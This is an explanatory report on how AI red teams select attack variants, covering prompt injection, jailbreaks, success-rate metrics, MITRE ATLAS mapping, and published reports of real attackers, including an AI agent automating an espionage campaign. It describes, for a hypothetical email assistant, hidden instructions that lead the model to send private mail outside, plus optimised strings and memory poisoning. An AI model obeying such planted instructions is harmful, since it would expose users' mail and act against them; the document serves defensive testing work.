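# How AI red teams decide which attack variants to build and test

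## What a red team has to choose between

An AI red team attacks an AI system so that the people responsible for it learn how it fails before someone hostile does. The team writes inputs meant to make the system misbehave, records what happens and reports the failures to whoever can fix them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...".

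*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. AI red teams grew out of these earlier teams. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from its existing red teams. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for ordinary software flaws and inputs that fool classifiers, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

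AI red teaming has not adopted every practice from red teaming in computer security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the security papers had a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team decides what to test. Sinha and colleagues want teams to use that stage to work out what their assets are worth and how likely anyone is to attack them.

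### The target and the attacks

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the model, the product and the system, which people conflate when they discuss attacks. In an email assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail and can send messages, the **model** is the neural network that reads and writes text. The **product** is the application built on it, including its access to the mailbox and its ability to send messages. The **system** is the product and its surroundings, including monitoring, engineering staff and users. (Ahmad and colleagues use "system" for something closer to Wang's product.) The distinction matters because a model can fail without anyone getting hurt, for instance if the product asks the user to confirm every outgoing message. A product can also be vulnerable even if its model behaves well.

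A **jailbreak** is a user input that gets a model to produce output its developer's policy forbids. A **direct prompt injection** is a user input that overrides the application designer's instructions to the model. Many jailbreaks work this way. In an **indirect prompt injection**, a third party plants instructions in content the AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the user is often the victim of these indirect attacks and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. An assistant asked to summarise a message cannot reliably distinguish the text it should summarise from instructions it should follow.

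An **attack family** is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness in the same general way, such as by hiding instructions in incoming mail. An **attack variant** is one specific version, with its own wording, language, format, route or target. A developer who blocks one variant usually remains vulnerable to others in the family. Computer security similarly lists kinds of weakness separately from individual vulnerabilities, and Sinha and colleagues recommend the same split for AI flaws that nobody knows how to patch. An **attack template** is a text pattern that testers can reuse with different harmful goals.

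The usual score is the **attack success rate**. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, give the classical formula:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i I(Q_i)}{|D|}$$

D is the set of test inputs, and I(Q) equals 1 if the model complied with the adversarial input Q and 0 if it did not. Studies differ mainly in how they decide whether the model complied. Some look for stock refusal phrases, while others use a second language model to classify the response.

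An attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success and whether it is measured per attack or per attempt. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports an 85% success rate against Llama Scout, a Meta model, but its breakdown of the 674 attacks lists 401 full jailbreaks, or 59.5%. The 85% equals the 573 recorded "findings" divided by 674, and 152 of those findings were of low severity. Each attack made about eleven attempts on average, so the rate per attempt would be different again. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that the success rate can change from one session to the next, and that it is misleading when the test inputs are unrelated to the application, such as questions outside banking sent to a banking chatbot.

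### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has 40 templates, 20 languages, 10 formats (plain text, an attachment, an encoding and so on) and 50 harmful goals. Any template can go with any language, format and goal:

40 × 20 × 10 × 50 = 400,000 variants

Real toolkits make the choice harder. The one Dheekonda and colleagues built for the security company Dreadnode has more than 45 attack strategies and more than 450 "transforms", which rewrite a prompt by translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in a role-play. Pairing every strategy with every transform for each of the 68 goals in their case study would make almost 1.4 million combinations, or somewhat fewer in practice, since not every transform suits every strategy. In that study, they ran three strategies and five transforms.

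Dheekonda and colleagues made 7,727 attempts in about three hours. At that pace, a red team could try 400,000 variants once each in less than a week. But models can answer the same input differently each time, so one attempt is weak evidence. Trying each variant five times through each of four routes into the mailbox would take eight million attempts, or more than four months of continuous running, and by then the developer would probably have changed the model.

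The team would learn nothing from most of those eight million variants, because most are near-duplicates. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2026) found that they could explain previously unseen jailbreaks as combinations of a few skills from earlier ones, and that the explanations improved as their collection of skills grew. *OpenRT* (2026), which describes an open-source testing framework, scored attack methods on the variety of their prompts. The best scored 0.82, and three methods that produced virtually identical prompts for different requests scored below 0.001.

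*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has a way to put a number on the redundancy. It breaks each jailbreak into building blocks and drops those that every candidate shares. The similarity ρ of two candidates is then the number of blocks they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. The effective number of candidates, with w as the weight of each, is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_u \sum_v w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}$$

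If all n candidates have equal weight and every pair has the same similarity ρ, this comes to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten variants with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.2. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, so even 400,000 variants with a similarity of 0.1 count as just under 10.

That is probably too harsh, because the formula measures what attacks are made of, and two attacks with nearly the same ingredients can have different results. Against Llama Scout, role-play wrappers succeeded every time and a simple encoding succeeded 75% of the time, with the same goals. Translating an attack may or may not change the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well even though the safety training was only in English. For such a model, testing most of the 20 languages would be wasted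 effort, but Bullwinkel and colleagues leave the question open for languages with less training text.

Automatic duplicate filters can miss a loss of variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that the average distance between attacking models' attacks fell by more than a third during training. At the end, a filter with a similarity cutoff of 0.95 flagged only 13% to 21% of the attacks as near-duplicates, since a paraphrase can use the same template and score below the cutoff. Repetitive attacks can also succeed more often than varied ones. In *OpenRT*, one repetitive method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, compared with 11% for a much more varied method.

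### What one variant costs

Writing the text of an attack is getting easier. A person can copy a published attack in minutes, and automated attackers now generate thousands of variants. Tailoring an attack to one product takes longer because somebody has to learn how the product behaves.

The test environment often takes more work to build than the attack itself. Testing a chatbot requires only a connection to it. For agents, which act through other software, Wang and colleagues describe a "huge engineering lift" that includes synthetic websites, virtual machines, and simulated network traffic. The email assistant needs a fake mailbox with believable correspondence, contacts to write to, and a way to catch outgoing messages before they reach anyone. Once the team has built the mailbox for the first hidden-instruction test, it can reuse it for later ones with almost no extra work, so the effort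 a variant takes depends heavily on what the team has already built.

Then somebody has to judge the results. This is easy when the question is whether the assistant forwarded a message, and harder when the result is text. Bullwinkel and colleagues find language models adequate for spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where they bring in specialists. Dheekonda and colleagues, who sell an automated product, concede that automated judges can score a partial answer with safety disclaimers as a full jailbreak, and they let human reviewers overrule the judges. If an automated judge left 1% of the eight million attempts above to a person, at two minutes each (the 1% and the two minutes are invented), the review would take about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

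A confirmed successful attack still needs triage, which means deciding what it is, how bad it is and who should deal with it. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a key challenge after a campaign. The team must work out whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if none does, whether to write one or change what the model should do.

Finally, the team has to keep the test current. NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at a particular moment, and that new attacks, further training or greater capabilities can change the result. A team that means to keep using a test has to rerun it after each significant update and repair it when the product's interface changes. Over two years, this upkeep may well take more work than writing the test did.

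### What the test is for

Whether a variant is worth building and testing depends on what the team wants from it. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* observes that purposes differ by tester, with a company selling a product worried about product safety and a national security body about harm to society at large. Even within one company, there are four competing purposes.

When a red team is looking for faults to fix, one successful attack is enough to reveal a fault, and a second that works in nearly the same way adds little. The best variant is therefore one unlike anything the team has tried. OpenAI's testers found that visual synonyms got past its image generator DALL-E's defences against sexual content, and the company strengthened the defences before release.

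When a red team is estimating risk for a release decision, failed attacks matter as much as successful ones, and the variants have to resemble what attackers will send, in roughly the same proportions. Including an ingenious attack that nobody will use distorts the estimate. Simply counting bad outputs distorts it too. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a higher count may only show that a company has expanded its testing.

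A red team can aim to produce training data. Developers can train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them, which takes many examples. Dabas and colleagues found that covering more adversarial skills mattered and that adding data alone was not enough. The set should probably also include harmless requests that look dangerous, because safety training commonly makes models refuse them. Lin and colleagues describe models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process.

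When a red team is *checking that a fix holds*, the most valuable variants are the near-duplicates that were useless for finding faults. The developer may have blocked only one wording, and the team can discover this only by testing the original attack and close variants of it. Majumdar and colleagues also want teams to verify that a fix has not created new problems, so some tests should cover ordinary use.

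Ahmad and colleagues also list outside expertise and independent assessment among their goals, but these affect whom to hire more than which attack to build.

### Four candidates for the email assistant

The assistant's red team has four candidate tests and cannot build all of them properly before release. In each test, the attacker wants to read the user's mail or send messages in the user's name.

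**Candidate A** is a plainly worded hidden instruction, copied from public sources and placed in an incoming email. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain how they describe attacks using a nearly identical example, in which a scammer emails an AI assistant that summarises mail. The attacker needs an email address but no skill. Once the fake mailbox exists, the test takes little work, though the developer may well have seen the same public sources.

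**Candidate B** is also a hidden instruction, but tailored to this assistant. The attacker opens an account, sends mail to it, watches what the assistant does and revises the wording until it works, before writing to the victim. Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic outside attacker has a limited number of tries, because the provider can ban accounts and patch the product. Building this attack takes a skilled person on the red team days rather than minutes, and an update to the assistant may stop it from working.

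**Candidate C** is a text string, often gibberish to a human reader, that a computer has optimised to push the model towards the attacker's goal. Optimising it takes either very many queries or access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that such methods need a lot of computation and that most commercial systems do not give the access they require. However, NIST reports that strings optimised on openly available models can also work on closed ones. Wang and colleagues object that anyone who holds the weights could retrain the model to drop its safeguards. This is a good objection for jailbreaks but a weaker one here, because the victim's mail goes through the provider's copy of the model and not the attacker's.

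**Candidate D** targets the assistant's credential rather than its model. The credential lets the assistant read and send the user's mail, and an attacker who steals it can do both without writing a prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the security adage that "real hackers don't break in, they log in", and in one of their own cases an outdated software component had left an AI video service open to attack. Testing D takes conventional security skills, which an AI red team may not have. Some people would therefore leave it to another team, on the view that AI and ordinary software have different problems. Sinha and colleagues disagree, because attackers target the weakest part of a system whether or not it involves AI. Their argument is stronger for this assistant, because stolen mail harms the user just as much when the model has behaved well.

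## How catalogues of known attacks produce a test list

A red team that works without a catalogue will mostly test attacks its members already know. Catalogues help because other people have collected and sorted attacks that worked elsewhere. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes two of the best known, ATT&CK for attacks on computer systems in general and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. A team can get a list of methods from either, but must largely choose the variants of each method itself.

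### Threat-informed defence

Both catalogues support **threat-informed defence**, which means choosing tests and defences based on what real attackers have done. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes practitioners of this approach as people who read their adversaries' playbooks and plan a defence from them. Sundar directs research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded group that works with member companies.

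The approach concentrates on methods because attackers find those hardest to change. The security analyst David Bianco illustrated this idea with his "Pyramid of Pain". An attacker can replace a blocked internet address in minutes, but has to learn a new method once the old one is detected. Rewording an instruction hidden in a prompt is about as easy as changing an address, so a list of known wordings becomes outdated much faster than a list of methods. Automation doesn't seem to change attackers' methods either. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that attackers who automate intrusions with AI agents work faster and try more paths, but use the same methods against the same weaknesses.

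ATT&CK sorts attackers' behaviour into levels. A **tactic** is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as getting in, stealing credentials or taking data out. A **technique** is a general way to achieve that, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of it. A **procedure** is how a particular attacker carried out the technique, which makes it the closest thing in ATT&CK to an attack variant. Security people call the three levels TTPs. MITRE's chart, called the matrix, has a column of techniques under each tactic. ATT&CK also lists mitigations (ways to prevent a technique from working) and the groups, campaigns and software in which each technique has appeared.

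Version 20 of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue came out on 13 October 2026. Its section on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and records 178 groups of attackers and 57 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Other organisations can describe their own cases in the same terms, as Anthropic has done with accounts it banned.

### ATLAS and its maturity labels

ATLAS has the same structure, with two tactics of its own. CyberDefenders, a security training site, explains them in its glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*. AI Model Access covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, from a public interface to the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation specific to attacking AI, such as training a stand-in model offline and developing the attack on it. Candidate C, the optimised text string, depends on both tactics.

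The catalogue is growing fast. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders counts roughly 101 techniques under 16 tactics, or about 170 entries with sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, cites MITRE for the same totals and also lists 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. A team using the September list would miss about a third of the May entries. CyberDefenders recommends citing the release instead of a fixed number, and a test plan should do the same.

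Much of the growth came through Secure AI, a project the Center started in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with helping to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They thank 16 organisations for contributing, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase.

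ATLAS draws on a wider range of evidence than ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", while ATLAS also includes "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups (MITRE, 2023). This made sense for a young field with few known incidents, but a team that takes its whole test list from ATLAS can spend much of its time on attacks that no attacker has ever used.

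Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has dealt with this by labelling each technique with its **maturity**, meaning the level of evidence behind its use:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter announced a filter for these labels in May 2026, along with a move to monthly releases. They say the filter helps users prioritise "emerging versus mature threats".

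A single incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized", so a technique that one attacker used once gets the same label as one that attackers use every day. A team also can't tell from the label whether the technique would work on a particular product. How the team should filter by label depends on the purpose of the test. A team estimating risk for next month's release could reasonably start with realized techniques, but one looking for unknown faults should probably include feasible techniques too, since the developer is less likely to have defended against them.

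### From catalogue to test plan

A team needs to describe its own system before a catalogue is much use. A guide to threat modelling with ATT&CK from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense starts with a diagram of how data moves through the system. The team then marks the parts and flows whose failure would defeat the system's purpose. For the email assistant, the diagram would show incoming mail, which any stranger can send, reaching the model. It would also show the two places where the serious damage happens: the model's requests reaching the function that sends messages, and the credential that connects the product to the mailbox.

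The team then looks for techniques that could attack the marked parts. The guide recommends structured brainstorming, for instance with an attack tree, which starts from the attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. It also recommends looking up what attackers have already used against the same kind of platform. The team can do the marking in Navigator, a web tool for annotating the matrix, because MITRE publishes the ATLAS data in a format that works with it.

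The four candidates match ATLAS entries roughly as follows:

| Candidate | Matching entries in ATLAS | What the team still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A: copied hidden instruction | LLM Prompt Injection, then Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Which published wording to copy, and where in the email to put it |
| B: tailored hidden instruction | As for A, after Discover AI Agent Configuration | How many tries the attacker gets |
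| C: optimised string | As for A, after work under AI Attack Staging | Which model to optimise against, and with how much computing power |
| D: stolen credential | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Where the product keeps the credential, and who can reach it |

In the table, "exfiltration" means taking data out, here by getting the assistant to send it. Candidate D is now on the same list as the prompt-based attacks, and a team of prompt specialists might have left it out without the catalogue. The search also turns up a test that nobody had proposed, based on the ATLAS entry AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has a sub-technique for memory. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, one hostile email might affect how it handles mail for weeks, and none of the four candidates would reveal that.

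Filtering by maturity helps this team less. Candidates A, B and C all depend on the same kind of prompt injection, so its maturity label can't help the team choose between them. The preparation for B and C has its own entries, whose labels may offer a hint, but a label for AI attack preparation in general is weak evidence about a particular attack on one email product.

The team can do better by rating each candidate itself, using MITRE's definitions. Candidate C is at least feasible, because NIST reports that strings optimised on open models can work on closed ones. It would count as demonstrated only if somebody made it work on a realistic assistant with its ordinary defences switched on.

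Case studies come next, because they show how techniques fit together. The team should check whether the target resembled its own system, what access the attacker had, and whether the case was an attack or a demonstration. The size of the loss is a poor guide to relevance. MITRE's 2023 fact sheet cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million, but a team testing an email assistant can learn little from it. Sundar's 2026 article uses ATLAS techniques to map attack paths against OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Those paths are a much better starting point because OpenClaw, like the email assistant, acts on its user's behalf.

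The last step is a plan for **adversary emulation**, which means testing a system by imitating a specific attacker or type of attacker. The plan puts the techniques in the order the attacker would use them and limits what the testers may know and use. For candidate A, the imitated attacker has only an email address. The testers send one message to the fake mailbox, a simulated user asks for a summary, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends private mail to an outside address. The testers should also record whether monitoring raised an alarm, because an attack does less harm if staff notice and stop it quickly.

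Red teams can reuse some of this work. In 2023 the ATLAS team released two plugins that added AI attacks to Caldera, MITRE's tool for emulating attackers. Cunningham and Dotter describe newer playbooks from Secure AI, which began with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots and let the tester swap one model for another. Swapping models should make it easier to repeat a test after an update, but the email team would still have to build its own mailbox. As of May 2026, MITRE was still planning to release the code and new Caldera plugins publicly.

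### Ranking the techniques

A team can follow all these steps and still have more techniques than time. For ATT&CK, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* offers a way to rank them, on the grounds that defending against every technique "is simply not practical". The project scores each technique on three factors:

- *Prevalence* is how often attackers use the technique.
- *Choke point* is how far attacks depend on it, so that stopping it would disrupt many of them.
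- *Actionability* is how well defenders can detect or mitigate it.

The Center's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* sets out a separate algorithm for each factor and combines the three results into one score. A very common technique can therefore rank below a rarer one that defenders can do much more about. An online calculator then produces a top ten for a particular organisation.

The prevalence scores came from 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021, according to Microsoft's description of the method on its website. The Center says contributors included the security company Fortinet, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and JP Morgan Chase. The project's documentation warns that "flawed inputs lead to flawed outputs" and that the top ten is only a starting point.

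The Center is now updating the method for ATT&CK. Sundar describes a version that will take prevalence from security vendors' public threat reports, and actionability from the detection strategies and mitigations that MITRE has linked to each technique. It will produce "no fixed list", because each organisation is meant to apply the scores to its own threats and defences. Sundar does not announce an equivalent for ATLAS.

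Prevalence is the hardest factor to carry over from ATT&CK to ATLAS. ATT&CK's 1.1 million sightings average about 6,000 per technique, while ATLAS has 57 case studies. Even if each case study involved ten techniques (an invented figure), that would make 570 sightings across 170 entries, or between three and four each. Some of those would be demonstrations by researchers, who choose attacks for being new or interesting, so a ranking based on these counts would partly measure what researchers like to publish.

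Actionability is also a problem, because although ATLAS lists mitigations, Sundar's plans for 2026 still included identifying the data sources and detection methods for attacks on AI systems. Actionability also suits defenders better than testers. Someone deciding which defence to buy should favour techniques with a good remedy. A red team may learn more from a technique with none, because the developer then needs to know how bad the problem is before deciding whether to ship the feature.

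Choke points carry over well, and a team can find them from its own diagram without any statistics. Candidates A, B and C all have to get the assistant to send a message, so a confirmation step before each outgoing message would obstruct all three, though candidate D, the stolen credential, would bypass it. The confirmation step is therefore a good target for the team to attack.

### What NIST and OWASP add

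On 9 November 2026, NIST published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, with comments open until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on AI agents and indexes attacks on them separately. It is intended partly for people who evaluate AI systems, but NIST presents it as a common language for later standards and practice guides to build on.

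The attacker's capabilities and knowledge are the useful part of this scheme for choosing tests. A, B and C share most of their ATLAS entries, but NIST's headings separate them because they require different knowledge and access. This does not rank the attacks, but the team has to write down what each one requires of the attacker.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October by OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, divides the work into eight successive phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The first three take place before any attack and supply the pre-engagement stage that Sinha and colleagues found missing from the research literature. The phases after exploitation also affect which tests a team chooses. A team that has to report on persistence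 has a reason to build the memory-poisoning test, and a team that has to assess impact cannot stop once the model produces a bad sentence.

The two documents therefore complement ATLAS fairly well. ATLAS supplies the methods, NIST's headings describe the attacker each method requires, and OWASP's phases put the work in order. A team using all three would still need another way to decide whether to spend an extra week on B or D.

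### Where catalogues fail

The most obvious weakness is how much one entry covers. All 400,000 of the invented variants in the earlier example might fit under a handful of ATLAS techniques. MITRE divides broad entries into sub-techniques, but ATLAS has only about 0.7 per technique, compared with 2.1 in the main part of ATT&CK. Adding more would help only up to a point. For example, ATLAS version 5.0.0 added LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, which covers injected instructions that wait for a later event but doesn't specify their wording, language or format. MITRE is probably right to stop there, because a catalogue of wordings would be enormous and out of date within weeks.

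Catalogues also depend on what people report. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources of statistics on attackers' behaviour. A third of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques appeared in none of them during the study period. Cyentia calls these gaps "blind spots" and also found that vendors reported widely different trends. This suggests that many of the gaps come from how companies watch and report, though attackers may have abandoned some of the techniques. The Center's renewed ranking will draw on vendors' public reports, so it may have the same problem.

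Reporting on AI attacks is at an earlier stage. The Center launched a scheme for sharing AI incidents in 2024, and *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) promised to circulate anonymised information about attacks and failures, which should encourage victims who don't want to be named. Yet NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, still lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current term for AI.) A method's absence from ATLAS is therefore poor evidence that attackers are not using it.

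Even a well-reported attack takes time to reach the catalogue. MITRE's list of ATLAS updates shows none between March and October 2024, so an entry finished in April would have waited six months. With monthly releases, a finished entry waits about two weeks on average. MITRE has also produced a first Rapid Response Report, as part of a faster process for analysing major incidents. These changes shorten the delay after an attack is reported, but they do less about the time before that, when an attacker is using a method and nobody has noticed or the victim has told no one. Filtering for realized techniques adds to the delay, because a technique has to appear in a known incident before it passes the filter.

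Then there is box-ticking. A matrix invites people to colour in its cells, and a manager may take a full matrix to mean a safe product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of hidden-instruction variants get past the email assistant. A team that tries one variant at random has a 95% chance of seeing it fail and marking prompt injection as covered. If it tries 20 independent variants, the chance of missing the weakness is

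$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

It would take 59 to bring that below 5%, and more if some were near-duplicates. Mapping between frameworks can make the coverage look even better. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. This saves a compliance department a lot of work, but it also means a single weak test can count towards several frameworks.

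Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a technology consultancy's assessment, takes nearly the opposite view. In the consultancy's experience, security risks become a checkbox exercise when teams lack a shared vocabulary, and ATLAS helps by providing one. Both views can be true, since teams are unlikely to test an attack properly if they can't name it, but may still test it once and move on if they can. The Center has not settled the matter for ATT&CK either. Sundar lists the meaning of "coverage" of a technique among the questions for research in 2026, though that question is more about detecting attacks than testing for them.

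MITRE's most promising remedy is to describe whole attacks instead of single techniques. The Attack Flow project, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, records how attackers combine techniques and in what order. Sundar planned to add ATLAS to the project's diagram tool during 2026. The Center has since released version 4, which helps defenders turn evidence from incidents into connected flows. A team testing the email assistant this way would follow each path from a stranger's email to a message leaving the mailbox, and try several variants at the step where the path is easiest to block. It would not mark prompt injection as tested just because the model ignored one hidden instruction.

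## What real attackers have been seen doing

MITRE builds its catalogues partly from reports of real attacks, which a red team can also read directly. These reports cover two kinds of attacker. Some misuse a model as a tool for tasks such as writing malware or propaganda, and their victims may never have used an AI product. Others attack an AI system itself, for instance by planting instructions where it will read them or by stealing its credentials.

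Misusing a model and attacking an AI system call for different tests. A team that wants to know whether a model will help criminals should study people who misuse models, then test jailbreaks. The email assistant's team mostly needs to know about people who attack AI systems, because its attackers want the user's mail rather than the model's help.

### Attackers who use a model as a tool

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed evidence on misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques. The sample therefore represents attackers whom Anthropic caught and could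 describe well, and they may differ a good deal from the rest.

For each account, the team summarised the activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques (counting sub-techniques), covering all 14 tactics in that version. Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation:

| What the attacker used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
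|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how worrying the misuse was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

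The techniques themselves changed less. The median account used 16 in each half of the year. Tool and malware development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while account discovery (looking up the user accounts on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%. Attackers seem to have moved somewhat towards asking for help with networks they had already entered.

Technical skill and the number of techniques an attacker knew were both weak guides to risk here, although security analysts have often assumed that the most dangerous attackers are skilled and know many techniques. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. (The team first removed skill from the score so that they wouldn't partly be correlating it with itself.) The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. Squaring these figures shows that each trait accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

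The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic attributes the small difference to the model now doing technical work that attackers once had to do themselves. The way accounts were selected may also have weakened the correlation between skill and number of techniques, since an attacker who did very little would have left too little detail to be included.

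Counting an attacker's techniques can understate the risk it poses. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign by an attacker that it calls GTG-1002 and considers state-sponsored. The attacker used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, and it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

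The difference was that the attackers automated much of the operation. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source tools for testing network security. The agent carried out reconnaissance, broke into systems, moved through networks and took data, with people stepping in at a few key moments. All 13,873 observations in the study fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that links the steps together and decides what to do next.

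A red team that chooses its tests from ATT&CK could therefore ask a model for help with each of the 30 techniques and still not test what made this attacker dangerous. It also needs at least one long test in which the model carries out several stages of an attack in a row.

OpenAI's reports cover more scams and propaganda. February's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and who sometimes use several companies' models in one operation. The full document, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight case studies, including four on covert influence operations and three on scams. In June, OpenAI reported on two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that were trying to influence American debates about AI and technology policy.

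OpenAI's October report is similar, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America, but local employees seem to have written much of what it published, without knowing whom they worked for. The contrast with the malware writers Anthropic reported may reflect what each company chose to publish as much as who uses which model.

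IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI saw no evidence in autumn 2025 that attackers were getting new offensive capabilities from its models. That finding no longer seems to describe attackers in general. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day attack that Google's analysts believe was developed with AI. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Criminals had planned to use the attack on a large scale against a popular administration tool. It let them bypass two-factor authentication, but they still needed a valid password. The analysts inferred that a model was involved from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score.

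Even so, they found that attackers mostly use models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. Some attackers got past a model's safeguards with simple methods, such as posing as security professionals with a legitimate reason to ask. A team choosing jailbreak variants could reasonably test plausible professional pretexts for writing and disguising malware before spending time on elaborate encodings.

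Little of this helps the email assistant's team, and filtering ATLAS for techniques from real incidents may not remove the irrelevant ones. Google's analysts matched what they saw to twelve ATLAS entries. Eleven came from attackers' own use of AI, including account registration, deepfakes and malware that queries a model. Only AI Supply Chain Compromise involved an attack on someone else's AI system.

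### Instructions planted on the web

The closest public evidence for candidates A, B and C comes from two searches of the web for hidden instructions. Google published the first in April 2026. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and assess whether it was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. These later steps were necessary because most of the matches came from harmless material, such as articles and research papers about prompt injection.

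Many of the remaining instructions were not malicious. Some website authors were playing pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include useful context, or assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Some wanted to keep AI agents away, and one of these authors sent agents to a page that never finished loading.

The malicious instructions were mostly crude. A small number were meant to steal data. Several were commands for the assistant to delete the user's files, but Google's researchers thought these were unlikely to work. Most of the people who wrote the instructions seemed to be experimenting or joking. In 2025, security researchers had published much stronger methods of stealing data, but Google found no significant use of them.

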